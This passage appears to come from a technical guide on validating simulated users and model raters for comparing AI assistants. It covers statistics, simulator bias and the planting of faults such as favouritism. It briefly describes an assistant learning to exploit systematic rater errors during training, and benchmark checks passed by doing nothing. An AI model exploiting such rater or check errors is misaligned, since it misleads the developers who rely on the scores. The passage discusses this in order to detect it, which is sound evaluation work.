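The profile helped a lot at the group level but hardly improved the prediction of individual ratings for documents. It also slightly worsened the ranking of the nine tutors, although with so few tutors this could be due to chance.

The correlation for whole assistants in document writing is only 0.37 because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven is close to arbitrary. The other two, both small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. A Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, is 0.93 for the same nine assistants. Either correlation alone would be misleading, because the simulation could identify the clearly worse assistants but couldn't put the similar ones in the right order.

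### Why grouping raises a correlation

Averaging removes some of the chance in individual ratings. Suppose that each rating is the true value for its group plus a random error that differs from one conversation to the next. The reliability r of a single rating is the share of the variation that comes from true differences between groups. The reliability of the mean of n ratings is then

Rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

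The 459 document conversations in 27 groups make 17 per group. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.15, an invented but plausible figure, then

R₁ = 0.15

R₁₇ = (17 × 0.15) / (1 + 16 × 0.15) = 2.55 / 3.40 = 0.75

The correlation that a researcher can expect between human and simulated ratings is

expected correlation = ρ · √(R(people) · R(simulation))

where ρ is the correlation between the true group values on the two sides. If people and the simulation agree perfectly about the groups (ρ = 1) and their ratings are equally reliable, the expected correlation is 0.15 for single conversations and 0.75 for groups of 17. The simulated user and the rater are exactly the same in both cases.

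Grouping verdicts is legitimate if the question is about groups. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant writes worse letters than blog posts doesn't need a correct verdict on every letter. But averaging can't remove an error that affects a whole group in the same way. If the rater scores long replies higher than people do, it will overrate a long-winded assistant in every conversation, and adding more conversations won't reduce the error.

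Comparing whole assistants instead of groups also leaves few data points. By the usual approximation, the correlation of 0.37 over nine assistants has a 95 percent interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. *AutoSim* (2026) also reports a wide interval for a simulated user of conversational search. The simulated user's ranking of 12 search systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with the ranking by NIST, the US standards institute, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.90. A correlation of 0.66 means that the two rankings put about 83 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order. On two later collections of questions, the correlation was 0.91.

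A ranking of whole systems can even be right for the wrong reason. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) advises caution with such rankings, especially when the systems are close in quality. Its model-based evaluator ranked recommender systems much as people's ratings of single turns did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.842. But simply measuring the variety of three-word sequences in each system's replies gave a correlation of 0.841. The better systems in this comparison evidently also had more varied wording, though varied wording doesn't make a recommendation good. The same measure could easily fail on a new system that was wordy and unhelpful.

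### When the rater is more generous than people

A correlation also does not measure whether the ratings are too high. A rater that scored every assistant exactly two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of error. Human participants filled in a survey about the assistant after each conversation, and language models answered the same questions about the same conversations.

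Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 most closely because its overall agreement with people was near the average for the models they tested.

| Survey question | Number of options | GPT-5.1's average minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 |
| Would you use it again for a similar problem? | 5 | +0.83 |
| Did it complete your task? | 5 | −0.15 |

The first two differences are further apart than they look, because 1.11 is more than half the range of a three-option scale, while 0.83 is about a fifth of the range of a five-option scale. GPT-5.1 was slightly strict about whether the assistant had completed the task, so no single correction would fix all its answers. Across the 31 models, the average survey error was between 22 and 38 percent of the range.

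A model may rate fluent messages as natural, while a customer who has to answer a string of questions about an order feels that they are dealing with a machine. This would explain why the largest error was in human-likeness, which depends more on the experience of the conversation than on its result.

Subtracting the average error for each question from the model's ratings would correct them only if the error were the same for every assistant. All the human participants talked to GPT-5.2, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.1 would overrate another assistant by more or less, or whether its ratings would put several assistants in the right order.

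The size of the error also depends on whose ratings are used for comparison. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read 100 conversations in which people had used an assistant for tasks such as cooking and home repairs. The sample had 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average was 3.0. The annotators tried to rate from the user's perspective but averaged 2.7. A model that matched these annotators would therefore be stricter than the users were, on average. A designer who wants to predict users' ratings should compare the model's ratings with theirs.

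### When a person is content with a wrong result

Zhou and colleagues also compared the participants' answers about task success with the benchmark's state check, and the two often disagreed. Of the 495 conversations, 63.6 percent passed the check. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed (roughly 127 of 180) to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed (roughly 104 of 315) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between the two verdicts was weak, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1.

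Some of the cases in the 33 percent are not real disagreements. Survey participants could answer that the assistant had not completed the task because of a policy that it had clearly explained. The check passed 81 percent of the conversations with this answer, since a refusal can be the correct outcome. Counting correct refusals as failures therefore overstates the disagreement between people and the check.

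#### Errors in the check itself

The expected result can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the user wants to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The assistant canceled the right reservations and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The check failed the assistant because the expected answer contained the number 1628.

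Errors also occur in the opposite direction. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench for which the correct solution makes no change to the database, so an assistant that does nothing passes the database comparison. For these tasks, a customer who says they got no help is a better source than the database.

#### Deciding who is right

Even when the check is correct, a contented person isn't necessarily mistaken. Three cases need different answers.

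A customer may be content because they believe something false, like the one who was told about a refund that the database doesn't show. In that case, the state check is right about whether the assistant did its job, and the customer will probably change their mind when the money doesn't arrive.

A user may also be content because the expected result was too narrow. Suppose the real office worker reads a 125-word goodbye email, likes it and sends it. The worker set the 120-word limit and is entitled to relax it. But if the same worker overlooks a mention of the layoffs and notices it only after Ruth has read the email, their earlier approval is weak evidence that the assistant helped.

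In the third case, the user's interests conflict with someone else's. An assistant that grants a refund against the shop's policy may delight a customer who knows all the facts, while the shop loses money. The customer's verdict can then differ from the check's result without any dispute about the facts, so the designer has to decide whether the test measures service to the customer or correct work for the company.

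A designer can separate these cases by asking the person twice, once after the conversation and again after showing them the final order, booking or file. If their opinion changes, they lacked relevant information when they gave the first rating. If it stays the same, the expected result may be too strict or the conflict may be with somebody else's rules. Zhou and colleagues asked only once, so nobody knows how their 70.6 percent divides among the three cases. Their participants were only playing customers and had no money to lose, which may have made them easier to please.

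A rater can match people's satisfaction ratings closely and still be a poor guide to whether an assistant completed its task. In *GAUGE*, three people rated 150 customer service conversations. The satisfaction ratings of two model judges correlated with theirs at 0.85 and 0.83, about as well as the people's ratings correlated with one another (0.85). But none of the five impressions that the people rated, including how helpful and how clear the assistant was, correlated with task success more strongly than 0.17 in either direction. All 25 assistants scored higher on satisfaction than on success.

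### Predicting one person's ratings

When there is no correct result to check, as in a chat with a fictional character, a person's own preferences matter much more. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to capture these preferences with a separate scoring guide, or rubric, for each user. Five volunteers chatted with a role-playing assistant and rated their satisfaction over 5,133 turns. For each volunteer, a language model compared high-rated replies with low-rated ones and wrote down what the person seemed to reward. For example, one rubric favors playful exchanges, and another favors warmth that develops slowly.

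The researchers then tested the rubrics on 1,206 turns from conversations they had set aside. They formed 20,477 pairs of turns that the same person had rated differently within one conversation, and checked whether the rater put each pair in the same order as the person had. A tie counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Some versions of the rater also saw the person's next message.

| Rubric | Without the next message | With the next message |
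|---|---|---|
| Written for the person | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| The same for everyone | 0.480 | 0.507 |

The rubric written for the person did better, and seeing the next message improved its results for all five users. But the best version averaged 0.613, so the rater still got nearly four pairs in ten wrong. Its scores also varied widely between users, at 0.743 and 0.712 for two of them but only 0.526 to 0.544 for the other three. The general rubric did better for one of those three.

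This test is hard because two replies in one conversation often differ only slightly. It is also a rater test, in which the real person wrote the next message. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, a simulated user trained on the person's messages writes it instead. If the simulated user reacts to a dull reply more politely than the person would, some of the gain from the next message may disappear.

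Repeating all the simulated conversations produced almost the same ranking of the benchmark's 16 assistants on the personal rubrics, with a correlation of 0.959. The scores are therefore repeatable, but the five volunteers might still rank the assistants differently. They had talked to only one assistant and never compared the 16. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human ranking to check against.

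### Predicting the results of interviews

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) did run a full test with several assistants. These assistants interview people for research, so the simulated participant has information for the interviewer to draw out but no task to complete. Each participant has 200 invented memories, six of them about the study's topic, and traits such as willingness to share sensitive details. When the interviewer asks a question, the simulator retrieves five memories that seem relevant and takes them into account when answering.

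Five interviewers each questioned 30 people on each of three topics, making 15 studies with 450 people in total. The topics were weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI at work. The same interviewers then questioned simulated participants on these topics, and Ivey and colleagues compared the average results on 12 measures. The mean Pearson correlation was 0.86, but the measures cover very different things.

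| Measures | Source of the result for human interviews | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight measures of the interviewer's questions and the participants' answers | A model that also scored the simulated interviews | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| Number of turns and length of answers | Counts | 0.94 and 0.85 |
| Overall experience | The participants' own ratings | 0.67 |
| Comfort | The participants' own ratings | 0.60 |

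Only the last two results compare a simulated verdict with a verdict from the people who took part, and they have the lowest correlations. With 15 studies, their 95 percent intervals are wide, from 0.25 to 0.88 for experience and from 0.13 to 0.85 for comfort. The other results are still useful for choosing an interviewer, because one that asks leading questions of simulated participants will probably ask them of people too. But such habits depend mostly on the interviewer, so the simulated participant doesn't have to be very accurate to reveal them.

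The transcripts suggest why comfort is harder to predict. When a question was too personal, simulated participants tended to say they didn't want to talk about it, and the interviewer moved on. People were less likely to say so. They often pressed a button that reported the question and told the interviewer to change its line of questioning, or left a note in the survey afterward, when the interviewer could no longer react. Experts had rated the simulated participants as realistic as the human ones, with averages of 3.51 and 3.34 out of 4, so realistic transcripts didn't guarantee good predictions of how people felt.

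The correlation for comfort also varied with the model that played the participants, from 0.37 to 0.96 across seven models. The highest value came from a small model with 4 billion parameters, but that result may be luck, and 15 studies are too few to justify choosing that model.

As with the profiles in SimulatorArena, the simulation relied partly on the human data. Ivey and colleagues used participants' descriptions of themselves and the length of their answers to decide how many simulated participants should be, say, talkative or reluctant to share. The problem is milder here because they matched the overall mix of people for each topic, not the individual whose rating they wanted to predict. A new topic would still need an estimate of the mix from another source.

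### What each level of agreement supports

A designer should use simulated verdicts only at a level where they have agreed with people on similar tasks.

| Where the verdicts agree with people | Reasonable use | Use that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | Deciding whether a particular user got what they wanted | Predicting the average rating, if the rater is too generous |
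| Groups of conversations | Finding kinds of task where an assistant does badly | Judging any one conversation in the group |
| Whole assistants | Screening out assistants that are clearly worse | Ordering assistants with similar scores |
| Average ratings for several assistants | Predicting roughly how people will rate a similar assistant | Explaining why people gave those ratings |

SimulatorArena's correlations of 0.33 and 0.36 are too weak to support decisions about single conversations. Squared, they suggest that the simulated ratings account for only about 11 to 13 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The agreement over 27 groups is good enough to suggest where an assistant needs work, provided people check the weakest groups before the developer spends much effort on them.

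The same evidence gives little reason to trust small differences on a leaderboard. When Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants with their best simulated users, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction in document writing, and the other scored 5.57. Because the simulation did poorly at ordering the seven similar assistants in the human study, a reader can conclude that the lowest-scoring assistant is worse than the others but not which of the 17 is best.

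When the verdicts are used to train an assistant, random errors in single ratings partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but the assistant can learn to exploit errors that always go in the same direction. For example, if the rater finds polished messages more human-like than people do, training will reward polish that users don't want. Before using a rater for training, a designer should therefore look for the kinds of reply it consistently overrates, even if its ratings correlate highly with people's.

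## Comparing assistants and testing whether the result holds

Suppose a developer tests two assistants on goodbye emails, with 200 simulated conversations each. Assistant A meets the private goal in 75 percent of its conversations and assistant B in 70 percent. Before concluding that A is better, the developer needs to check separately whether the difference is due to chance, whether the simulated user happens to suit A, and whether the rater overlooks A's mistakes.

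### How many conversations a five-point gap needs

Luck is the easiest to check. If all the conversations are independent, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.045

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −3.7 to 13.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with B being the better assistant.

To plan a larger test, the developer chooses its power, which is the chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the real gap is as large as assumed. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, each assistant needs

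n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 conversations.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples this number, so distinguishing 70 from 72.5 percent takes about 5,100 conversations with each assistant. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can do this calculation.

Comparing more than two assistants also raises the chance of a false positive. Nine assistants make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5 percent level. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, in which the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. The correction has to include every pair tested, not only those the developer wants to report.

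### Using the same tasks for both assistants

A test rarely has 1,250 different tasks. More often, it has a hundred or so and repeats them, and repeated conversations about one task are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool and splits the variance of an assistant's average score into two parts:

variance = (V(tasks) + V(runs) / K) / n

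Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. V(tasks) measures how much the assistant's true success rate differs between tasks, and V(runs) measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. More runs per task reduce only the term containing V(runs).

In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V(tasks) 1/12 and V(runs) 1/6. Then 1,250 conversations on 1,250 tasks give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while ten runs of each of 125 tasks give 2.8. A developer who treated the repeated runs as independent would report an interval half as wide as it should be. Running each task twice instead of once would lower the variance by a third, and running it four times would halve it, but no number of runs could lower it by more than two-thirds.

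This mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found that standard errors were 40 to 60 percent too small in typical language model evaluations.

Giving both assistants the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out. The developer subtracts B's score from A's on each task and then averages the differences. The standard error becomes

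SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2·r·SE(A)·SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two assistants' scores across tasks. If r is 0.5, the comparison of 70 with 75 percent needs about 625 tasks, each attempted once by both assistants. If r is 0.3, it needs about 875. Miller calls this improvement "free", because assistants tend to find the same tasks hard.

The simulated user may still word its request differently for each assistant, or answer the same question more fully for one than for another. Averaging several runs per task reduces this noise. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes variation in its output, is a poor substitute. Miller warns that this can change the behavior under test and even increase the variation between tasks. A simulated user that always says the same thing also represents fewer real people.

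A developer can check the whole procedure by comparing assistant A with itself under two names. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a test, using two samples from the same model. If repeated comparisons show a significant difference much more than 5 percent of the time, the intervals are too narrow.

Small simulations can give unstable results. *SimGym* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to predict how changes to online shops affect the share of visitors who add something to their cart. Its researchers ran the same simulation twice for 20 shops. With 50 simulated shoppers per run, the two runs agreed on the direction of the change in about 51 percent of shops, no better than chance. With 700 shoppers per run, they agreed in about 73 percent.

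### What a larger sample can't correct

A repeatable result can still be wrong. Replacing the simulator changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* and by 15.2 in Jain and Sandhu's study. Both changes are larger than the five-point gap between A and B, and more conversations with the same simulator wouldn't reveal them.

The simulator's bias matters less if it is the same for both assistants. In the invented figures below, A asks good questions and B mostly guesses.

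| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with people | 75% | 70% |
| With a simulator that is equally easy on both | 83% | 78% |
| With a simulator that leaks the goal | 77% | 80% |

In the second row, both success rates are too high, but the difference between them is correct. In the third row, the leak helps B more because B wouldn't have asked for the information, so the worse assistant scores higher. Running 100,000 conversations would give the developer a very narrow confidence interval but wouldn't correct this error.

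*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) turns this into a rule for simulated studies. If the estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest, the researcher should stop, because no sample size will make the result reliable. If the bias is smaller, the researcher subtracts it from the effect and plans a sample large enough to detect what remains. In a comparison of assistants, the relevant bias is the error in the gap between them. If that error could be three points, only two points of a five-point gap remain, and detecting two points takes about six times as many conversations as detecting five.

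*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) limits the sample size instead, seeking the largest number of simulated survey answers whose confidence interval still contains the human result as often as it should. This number is lower when the model's answers are less like people's. Using more answers than this makes the interval misleadingly narrow.

#### Why several simulators can be wrong together

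Repeating the test with other simulators is worthwhile, but they may share the same error. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries. All six models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and checking whether the models agree can't reveal that shared part.

About 65 percent of the shared part was also constant across countries, so that portion canceled out when Zerhoudi compared countries. But the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for a single country's result to 16.6 for the difference between two countries.

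Disagreement between the models was still a useful sign of error. In pairs where one difference was wrong by more than ten points and the other wasn't, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 87 percent of the time. But when Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of differences with the most disagreement, 54.8 percent of the rest were still wrong by more than ten points, down from 63.7 percent. These percentages leave out the many cases where the data couldn't settle the question. The study used survey answers, so the figures may not apply to conversations, but simulated users built on similar models could easily share errors too.

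The description given to a simulated user can matter as much as the model that plays the user. In one case in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared two revisions of a contract letter by how often simulated clients said they would accept each one. When the clients had detailed descriptions, the same revision had the higher acceptance rate with each of three models. When the researchers removed the descriptions with one of these models, that revision went from 17.25 percentage points ahead to 15.5 behind. Other parts of the prompt also changed, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole reversal.

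Unstated details can also distort a single comparison. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment with simulated users is really an observational study. If the private goal omits the office worker's age or job, the model may assume different ones after talking to A than after talking to B, so the two assistants serve slightly different people. Writing down any detail that could affect the verdict reduces this risk.

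### Planting faults in the simulated user

Developers often check a simulator by scoring its realism or how well it follows its instructions. They can test the score by breaking the simulator on purpose and seeing whether the score drops. Researchers at UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a study of this kind in November 2026, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

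The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with an assistant on things like apps, games and documents. A language model summarized each user's goal, constraints, preferences, manner and reasons for stopping, and a simulated user then replayed the session with a new assistant. For every normal replay, the researchers made a faulty one with the same opening message, files and assistant, and the same model simulating the user, but changed one part of the setup.

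They planted ten faults and scored the replays with three earlier sets of measures, adapted from SimulatorArena, SWE-Together (a test of coding assistants) and *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026).

| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The user's constraints are deleted | Missed | Missed | Caught |
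| The user writes in another style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| The user switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The user helps to debug the work | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The user states every requirement in the first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The user stops early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The user approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The user stays dissatisfied, as with the original assistant | Caught | Caught | Caught |
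| The user favors one assistant | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Total caught** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

#### What counts as catching a fault

For each pair of replays, the researchers subtracted the faulty replay's score from the normal one's. A measure caught the fault if the 95 percent interval for the average difference was entirely above zero. They also compared randomly drawn groups of 100 sessions, repeating the draw 200 times. In this comparison, a measure caught the fault if the normal group scored higher in at least about 97.5 percent of the draws. A set of measures got credit if any of its measures caught the fault in either comparison.

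This standard is generous because a set with more measures has more chances to succeed, and a tiny drop counts as much as a large one. The researchers' new set caught early stopping because one of its measures favored the normal replay in 56 percent of pairs, with ties counted as half.

#### Users who approve broken work

The combined scores from all three earlier sets tended to be higher for simulated users who approved broken work. The faulty replay won 66 percent of pairs with SimulatorArena's combined score, 63 percent with VISTA's and 71 percent with SWE-Together's, again with ties counted as half. A developer who selected conversations by these scores would therefore have kept more of the bad ones.

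VISTA's measure of realism helps explain its result. Lu and colleagues have a language model check whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and background knowledge, but they don't compare the messages with real users' behavior. A simulated user who wants a logo can pass all three checks even if it happily accepts a text prompt for making one instead of the logo itself.

People don't easily notice such faults either. When two raters compared normal and faulty replays, they identified the faulty one 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They did better when the simulated user approved broken work (66 percent), but no better than chance when it stated its requirements too early. Reading a few conversations is therefore a weak check unless the reader knows what to look for.

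#### Favoring one assistant

Favoritism is the most serious fault for a claim that assistant A beats assistant B. The simulated user excuses the favored assistant's errors, accepts imperfect work from it and gives it warmer feedback, but otherwise keeps its goal and style. Each conversation can look normal even when the favoritism changes the ranking, and none of the three earlier sets detected it.

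The new set revealed the planted fault when the simulated ranking of assistants was compared with a ranking from real users. The fault lowered the agreement between the rankings by 0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The method works much better when the fault is widespread. The measure scored a normal collection above a faulty one 99 percent of the time when all of the favored assistant's conversations were faulty, but 55 percent of the time when only a tenth were.

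It also needs a trustworthy ranking of the same assistants by real users. A developer with two new assistants doesn't have one, since the test is supposed to produce it. The developer can still run the simulator on older assistants that people have already ranked. They can also try a second simulator from another company, in case the first gives higher scores to text written by a related model.

### Three levels of checks

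To produce the simulated ranking, a language model labels each of the user's reactions as accepting the work, extending the request, correcting, redirecting or rejecting. The end of the session counts as a stop. An assistant's satisfaction score is

satisfaction = (accept + stop − correct − reject) / (all labeled reactions + stops)

In the bad conversation about Ruth's email, the simulated user corrects the first draft, says thanks for the second and leaves. If the model labels the thanks as acceptance, the score is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, although the email meets only two of the five requirements. The formula adds a point for stopping whether the user is satisfied or has given up.

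The comparison of rankings is the first of three levels in the new set.

| Level | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Simulated with real rankings of the assistants | Whether the order and the size of the gaps match |
| Population | All simulated users with all real ones | Kinds of request, message statistics, reactions to errors, and how much of the information comes from the user |
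| Individual session | Each replay with the session it came from | Whether the user keeps the same goal, constraints, style and standards |

Each level produces a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their geometric mean. The researchers applied the set to six simulators, using 351 real sessions and nine assistants.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual session | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
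| New profile-based simulator with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| New profile-based simulator with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| New profile-based simulator with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator is best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the assistants most accurately, although others behaved more like real users. Its Kendall correlation of 0.67 means that it put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the new simulator with Sonnet 5. Developers would therefore choose one simulator to compare assistants and another to produce realistic conversations.

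#### How far to trust the new checks

The new set caught all ten faults, but its designers chose those faults and built the set in response to what the earlier sets had missed. The perfect result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had planted the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the reactions behind both the simulated and the real ranking. If it mislabels polite messages as acceptance in both, the rankings can agree because they share the same error.

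Two errors can also cancel out. The normal simulated users held longer conversations than real users, so cutting their conversations short made them score as more realistic on the population measures. The new set detected this fault only because it also checked individual sessions.

A measure that detects a fault on average may still sort individual conversations poorly. Across the five faults aimed at individual sessions, the best new measure scored the normal replay higher than a faulty one 62 percent of the time. A cutoff that removed 95 percent of the faulty replays would also have removed 90 percent of the normal ones.

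A developer can run a small version of this experiment before comparing A with B. For the farewell email, one faulty simulator could approve every draft, a second could state the word limit at the start, and a third could favor A. If the planned checks miss the third, the developer can't use them to rule out favoritism as the reason for A's lead.

### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

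A developer who can afford a few hundred human conversations can use them to correct a much larger simulated sample. People attempt a random selection of the tasks, and simulated users attempt all of them with the same assistant. The corrected success rate is

estimate = H + λ × (S(all) − S(matched))

where H is the success rate with people, S(all) the simulated success rate on all tasks, S(matched) the simulated rate on the tasks that people also attempted, and λ a weight.

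Suppose an assistant succeeds with people on 66 percent of 200 tasks. With simulated users, it succeeds on 80 percent of those tasks and on 78 percent of the full set of 5,000. The 200 tasks were evidently a little easier than average. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 66 + 0.4 × (78 − 80), or 65.2 percent. The simulator's general leniency doesn't affect the estimate, because it raises both simulated success rates equally.

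#### How many people the simulation saves

Let ρ be the correlation between the human and simulated results on single tasks, and let σ(H) and σ(S) be their standard deviations. If the simulated sample is so large that chance barely affects S(all), the variance of the estimate with n human conversations is

(σ(H)² − 2·λ·ρ·σ(H)·σ(S) + λ²·σ(S)²) / n

The weight that makes this smallest is λ = ρ·σ(H)/σ(S). Putting it into the formula leaves

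σ(H)² × (1 − ρ²) / n

which is the variance from the human conversations alone, multiplied by (1 − ρ²). The table shows how many human conversations this saves, and how many each assistant would still need in the comparison of 70 with 75 percent.

| Correlation on single tasks (ρ) | Human conversations saved | Still needed for each assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,250 |
| 0.3 | 9% | about 1,140 |
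| 0.5 | 25% | about 940 |
| 0.7 | 49% | about 640 |
| 0.9 | 81% | about 240 |

SimulatorArena's correlations of 0.33 and 0.36 for single conversations would save only 11 to 13 percent. Its higher correlations for groups of conversations don't apply to this formula, which uses single tasks. In the example with 200 people, a correlation of 0.35 lowers the standard error only from 3.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

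Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, derived the result in a form that separates out disagreement between human raters:

variance = (σ(f)² × (1 − ρ²) + σ(a)²) / n

In this version, σ(f)² is the variation in quality between answers, σ(a)² is the variation between raters judging the same answer, and ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average opinion of many raters. The automatic score can reduce only the error that comes from σ(f)². If the two kinds of variation are equally large, as they nearly were for several of Chaganty and colleagues' questions, even a perfect automatic score saves only half the human ratings. Chaganty and colleagues saved 7 to 13 percent when they evaluated summaries and answers to questions. They also showed that no unbiased method using the same automatic score could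 do better in general, so a larger saving requires a better score or more consistent raters.

#### Work with simulated people

The closest applications of this method to simulated people are in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product or message, rather than in long conversations with assistants. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) uses language models with personas to reduce the number of people such a test needs. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a small human sample with a large set of predictions. The aim is to need fewer participants when the predictions are good and to do no worse than an ordinary test when they are bad.

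*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) reports that, in data from the website Upworthy, uncorrected outputs from language models recovered only 39 percent of the effect found with people. Calibrating the outputs to human results closed the gap, but this only works if the relationship between simulated and human results is the same in the new test as in the calibration data.

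Relying on that condition is risky when the assistants are new. A correction learned from older assistants may fail on a new one that asks more questions, because the simulator's errors could affect the new assistant differently. People should therefore try both A and B, and the developer should correct each success rate separately before subtracting one from the other.

*PRISM-X* (2026) paired each participant with a simulated user, which was given the participant's demographic details and description of their values. Both talked with the same four models and ranked them. A developer could use paired results like these to measure ρ before deciding how many more people to recruit.

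### Leaving small differences to real users

Simulated users can also help to choose which assistants to test with real users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, does this. For each proposed change to its customer service assistant, the team sets a criterion in advance and tests the current and new versions with the same simulator settings. A new version that meets the criterion can go into a live test with customers, which settles smaller or unclear differences.

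In one round, the team tried 29 setups in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a new model. In the live test, the share of sessions customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in how likely customers were to recommend the service.

The live result is good evidence that the chosen version was better than the old one, but it can't show how many good versions the simulation rejected. Alcobaça and colleagues also found a high correlation between simulated and real scores, but it is based on only four versions of an earlier assistant, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

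### What a report of results should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat these checks. The table gives invented figures of the kind the developer of A and B might report after a larger test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 400 tasks, three runs each with both assistants |
| Difference | A ahead by 5 points; 95% interval from 1 to 9, paired by task |
| What the interval covers | The choice of tasks and chance differences between runs, but not the choice of simulator |
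| Simulated user | Model, version, full prompt, disclosure rule and stopping rule |
| Second simulator | A ahead by 2 points; interval from −2 to 6 |
| Leaks | 4% of private items with A and 6% with B; an assistant that never asks succeeds in 31% of conversations |
| Verdict | A second model with the private goal; agreed with people on 85 of 100 conversations (κ = 0.66) |
| Planted faults | The checks caught four of five and missed favoritism |
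| Human conversations | 150 with each assistant; A 68%, B 66%; interval for the gap from −9 to 13 |
| Exclusions | None |
| Other comparisons | No other assistants or prompts tested |

The third row prevents a common misreading, because an interval with no explanation could reflect the limited number of tasks, variation between random seeds (the numbers that set the chance element in each run), both or neither. Kantharuban and Mueller, for example, state that their intervals reflect the limited number of tasks, but they don't separately estimate variation between seeds.

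Excluding conversations where the simulator made mistakes can leave one assistant with an easier set of tasks, as excluding leaky conversations can. Kantharuban and Mueller also report a success rate that leaves out failures caused by the user or the environment, and they note that comparisons based on it use separately selected samples. The developer should report success rates with and without the exclusions.

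Published work often omits the chance-corrected agreement in the verdict row. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report it. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. For deployment decisions, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa.

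Claims should match the evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that success with a simulator shows only that an assistant can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need separate checks with people. In the invented example, the developer can say that A did better than B with the first simulated user. Tests with the second simulator and with people didn't show which assistant was better, so the developer can't yet say that A writes better goodbye emails for office workers.
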